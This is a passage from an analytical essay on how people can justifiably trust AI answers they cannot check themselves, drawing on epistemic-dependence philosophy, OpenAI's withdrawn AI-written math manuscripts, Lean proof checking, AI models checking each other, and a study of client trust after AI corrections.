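Physicians who could use reference works were right on 36% of the hard cases, compared with 22% for those who could not, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). A reference work gives a physician the results of checks that other people made. The researcher with the citation tool also depends on such checks, because she opens her five papers to find out whether each one supports her claim but does not repeat their experiments.

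In a 1985 paper, the philosopher John Hardwig called this reliance on what other people know epistemic dependence. He argued that a person has good reason to believe something if she has good reason to believe that somebody else has good reason to believe it. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. If people could know only what they had checked for themselves, none of the authors would know the paper's result. Hardwig concluded that deferring to someone better informed is sometimes more rational than thinking a question through for oneself.

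The second "good reason" is the difficult one, because a layperson who can't judge an expert's work has to rely on some other sign of expertise, and that sign may be false. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her because they didn't know this, and they could reasonably have assumed that someone had checked. Hardwig's argument justifies relying on checks that somebody actually made, but patients usually can't tell whether anybody did.

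Patients can rely on a doctor's medical degree, and the nearest equivalent for an AI is the results of tests that someone has run on it. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of trust in a system. Trust is intrinsic when the user can follow how the system reaches an answer and the process matches what she considers good reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from evaluation, such as an expert's endorsement, a record of results in use, or test scores. They call either kind warranted only if the system's actual trustworthiness caused it.

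Intrinsic trust is hardest to get where the system has more expertise than the user, because she lacks the knowledge to judge its reasoning. It can still be useful there, as the hand-sanitiser case shows. Extrinsic trust requires her to know that the evaluators were competent and honest and that they tested the system on cases like hers, but she doesn't need to follow the system's reasoning.

Durán and Pozzi split trust differently, into reliance and an "extra factor" such as goodwill or commitment, which some philosophers say no machine can have. They compare two approaches to reliance. Transparency means revealing how an algorithm works so that people can understand its output. Computational reliabilism means looking for signs that the process reliably gives valid results, even if nobody can follow its inner workings. Those signs are the system's technical robustness, its fit with established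 computer-based science, and the way a scientific community comes to accept its results.

One sign that a diagnostic system is robust would be that it gives the same diagnosis when someone describes the same patient in different words. Acceptance by the medical community is a weaker sign than it looks. It is evidence if physicians tested the system before accepting it, but if each of them accepted it because the others had, the system may have been tested only once or not at all.

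Outside evaluation also helps when a check takes more effort than the task is worth. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes ten hours and would save each user five minutes on average. It isn't worth doing for one user, but it makes up the ten hours once 120 people use the result. The result is an average, though. A physician who knows that a system is right on 83% of hard cases still can't tell whether its answer for today's patient is among the 17% it gets wrong.

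### What a proof checker guarantees

In mathematics, someone else can check the particular answer when the user cannot. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 groups of mathematical results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that it withdrew three within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two took from it, and that OpenAI also revised 14 more. Reports disagree about who found the mistake. Some credit outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credited an internal audit.

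Even specialists struggled to check the collection by reading it. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried about the proofs that had no computer-checked version, which were more than half of the total, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). According to OpenAI's repository, about 42% of the main results had such a version. In November the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, put the share of papers with one at about 45%.

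Those versions are in Lean, the proof checker introduced earlier. An author writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. A small core program, called the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, from theorems it has already accepted, or from a short list of axioms. If an argument needs a quantity to be positive and a sign error has made it negative, some later step won't follow, and the kernel rejects the proof. It applies the same rules whether the proof was written by a careful person, a careless person or a language model.

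The kernel doesn't check whether the formal theorem is the one the author meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone defines a prime in Lean as a number above 1 that is divisible by 1 and by itself, and forgets to add "and by nothing else". Every number above 1 would then count as prime, and the conjecture would become trivial, because any even number above 2 is 2 plus a number above 1. Lean would accept a very short proof, which would be correct for that definition but would not prove Goldbach's conjecture.

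A person therefore has to read the formal statement, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions in it. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, so an author can't hide the hard part in a new axiom. Reading the statement takes expertise but much less work than reading the proof, which may run to several hundred pages for a theorem that fits on one. Reading the statement matters more when an AI writes both the statement and the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system from the company Axiom that translates a problem into Lean and then develops a proof, while a separate checker verifies every step. If the translation makes the problem easier, the checker will still accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

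Lean also doesn't measure whether a result is worth having. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one of those had a Lean proof.

With a Lean proof, readers trust the kernel, the library of shared definitions, and whoever compared the formal statement with the original claim, so they no longer need to trust the author's care or honesty. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result, and quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, on how it lets mathematicians work with people they have never met. Authors also use formal proof to check their own work. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, contrasts Tom Hales, who wanted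 to convince the world that his proof of a famous conjecture about packing spheres was correct, with Peter Scholze, who wanted to convince himself that one of his own proofs was.

Trusting the kernel is better than trusting an author because the kernel is small and the same for every proof. People have to examine it only once, and other programs can recheck the proofs it accepts. A fault in the kernel could in principle affect every theorem that depends on it, but many mathematicians would have reason to look for one.

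### A second AI as the checker

Most diagnoses and literature reviews can't be written as formal proofs, so users often ask a second AI. Lee tried this on one of the prominent results in OpenAI's collection. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that the model GPT-5.6 Sol called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This verdict is weak evidence. A model that can't find a proof itself may well reject a correct one because the result is surprising. The generalist's disagreement with MAI-DxO has much the same weakness.

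A second model may also miss the errors that the first one makes. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a model proves 400 of them and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 5% of the other 3,600. Then 180 of its 580 apparent proofs, or 31%, are wrong. (This is one reason to want the failures published too, as Sutherland does. Without them, readers can't estimate how many chances the model had to produce a convincing mistake.)

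If a second model catches 80% of the errors in 180 wrong proofs, 36 remain, and a third model that is equally accurate and errs independently leaves about seven. Suppose instead that half of the 180 proofs depend on a false claim that all three models learned from similar training texts. The second model then leaves 108 wrong proofs and the third about 94, and adding more models of this kind will never bring the number below 90. The models' agreement on those 90 proofs would look like three separate checks, even though none of the models can detect the error.

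A model can check another model's answers more reliably when it has evidence the other lacked. Nori and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to grade diagnoses, including those from the version of MAI-DxO that ran on o3. Shared errors mattered less because the grader had the full case file, with the true diagnosis, and only had to judge whether the proposed diagnosis was equivalent to it. Physicians also graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the model on five. In four of those cases, they thought it was too strict. This agreement gives readers a reason to accept the model's grades on the remaining diagnoses.

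MAI-DxO also contains an internal check. One language model plays five doctors, one of whom looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. UA.News reports that the full setup raised GPT-5's accuracy on the hard cases by only about four points, from 78.9%, but raised a weaker model's, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.4% to nearly 69%. The setup also changes how the system chooses tests, so the internal check may account for only part of either gain.

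Researchers could use OpenAI's collection to measure how well AI models check mathematics. The manuscripts with Lean proofs would show how often a model rejects correct work, as long as the formal statements match the papers. The withdrawn ones would show whether it finds real errors, but there are too few to estimate a detection rate, so researchers would have to plant more errors. An AI can also translate a manuscript into Lean instead of judging it directly. Lean's kernel then rejects any mistake in the proof, and people have to check only the formal statement.

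### When clients see the correction

Many people encounter AI checks through a doctor or advisor who uses AI. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested how clients react to such checks. They had 157 people play a student planning a course schedule with a human advisor. For about half of them, the advisor failed to notice that a chosen course was invalid. Depending on the group, the advisor then found the mistake in a rule book, asked an AI to verify the schedule, or received an automatic alert from an AI. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule, but nobody could check it themselves.

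After a mistake, participants trusted the advisor less and were less willing to use the advisor again, even though the mistake had been corrected. Without an AI, the average trust rating was 64 out of 100 when the advisor made a mistake and 85 when the advisor did not. When the advisor had asked the AI for help, the averages were 67 and 83. Participants who saw the AI catch a mistake did not trust the AI measurably more than those who saw no mistake. The drop in trust in the advisor was smallest with the automatic AI, but the differences between the arrangements could be due to chance.

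Participants had little to judge the AI by, since they had seen it act only once and it was always right. Kim and colleagues suggest that a visible correction shows both that the process can recover from errors and that the advisor needs help. A calculation of how a client might update her beliefs supports this. Suppose she expects 10% of the advisor's recommendations to be wrong, as firmly as if she had seen one error in ten, and has no idea how good the AI is, so she gives it a 50% chance of catching an error. She then expects 5% of the final advice to be wrong. If she sees one error and one successful correction, her estimate of the advisor's error rate rises to 18% and her estimate of the AI's detection rate rises to 67%. She now expects about 6% of the final advice to be wrong, compared with 4.5% if the advisor had simply been right.

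A small loss of trust in the whole arrangement is therefore reasonable, and participants' ratings of the adviser and AI as a team did fall somewhat after a mistake. This gives advisers a reason to hide their corrections from clients, since showing them may lose more trust. Clients would learn more from knowing how many errors get past both the adviser and the AI, which they can't tell from one correction.

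### Is this still trust built through checking?

Other people's checks can build a user's trust in the epistemic sense, by justifying it. One test of whether her trust rests on a check is whether she would still trust the answer if the check had failed or nobody had made one. A mathematician who accepts a theorem because Lean accepted its proof would not accept it if Lean had rejected the proof. Someone who accepts one of the other manuscripts because OpenAI published it is relying on the company's reputation, unless she knows of a check that the manuscript passed. Alemi's patients are the extreme case, since they trusted her for years although she lacked the qualification that should have justified their trust.

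A physician who uses MAI-DxO because of its scores is somewhere in between. She would presumably be less willing to use it if it had been right on only 40% of cases, so the tests support her trust. But they support a general willingness to consult the system on hard cases, and they provide much less evidence about how it would do with a patient who may not be ill.

There is less support for the causal sense, in which successful checks make people trust more, when users cannot check the answer. Kim and colleagues' participants watched a check succeed and did not trust the checker more. People who can't judge an answer may not know how to interpret a check on it either, which is a reason for evaluators to explain what their tests could have caught.

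The constitutive reading, the view that trust is itself a practice of checking, fits these cases only if the practice belongs to a whole community. A mathematician who uses a Lean-checked theorem without reading its proof takes part in that practice, but she doesn't check the proof herself. The trust would then belong mainly to the community, and her own attitude would be closer to Nguyen's idea of trust as not questioning.

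A user who cannot check the answer still needs to find out who tested the system, whether the test could have exposed the kind of error she fears, and whether her case resembles the ones tested. In medicine, this takes less expertise than making the diagnosis, but she may have to rely on someone else for parts of it, and then she needs a reason to trust that person. Her trust is safer if it rests partly on something she can observe. For example, a patient may not be able to judge a diagnosis of poisoning but can confirm that she swallowed hand sanitiser.
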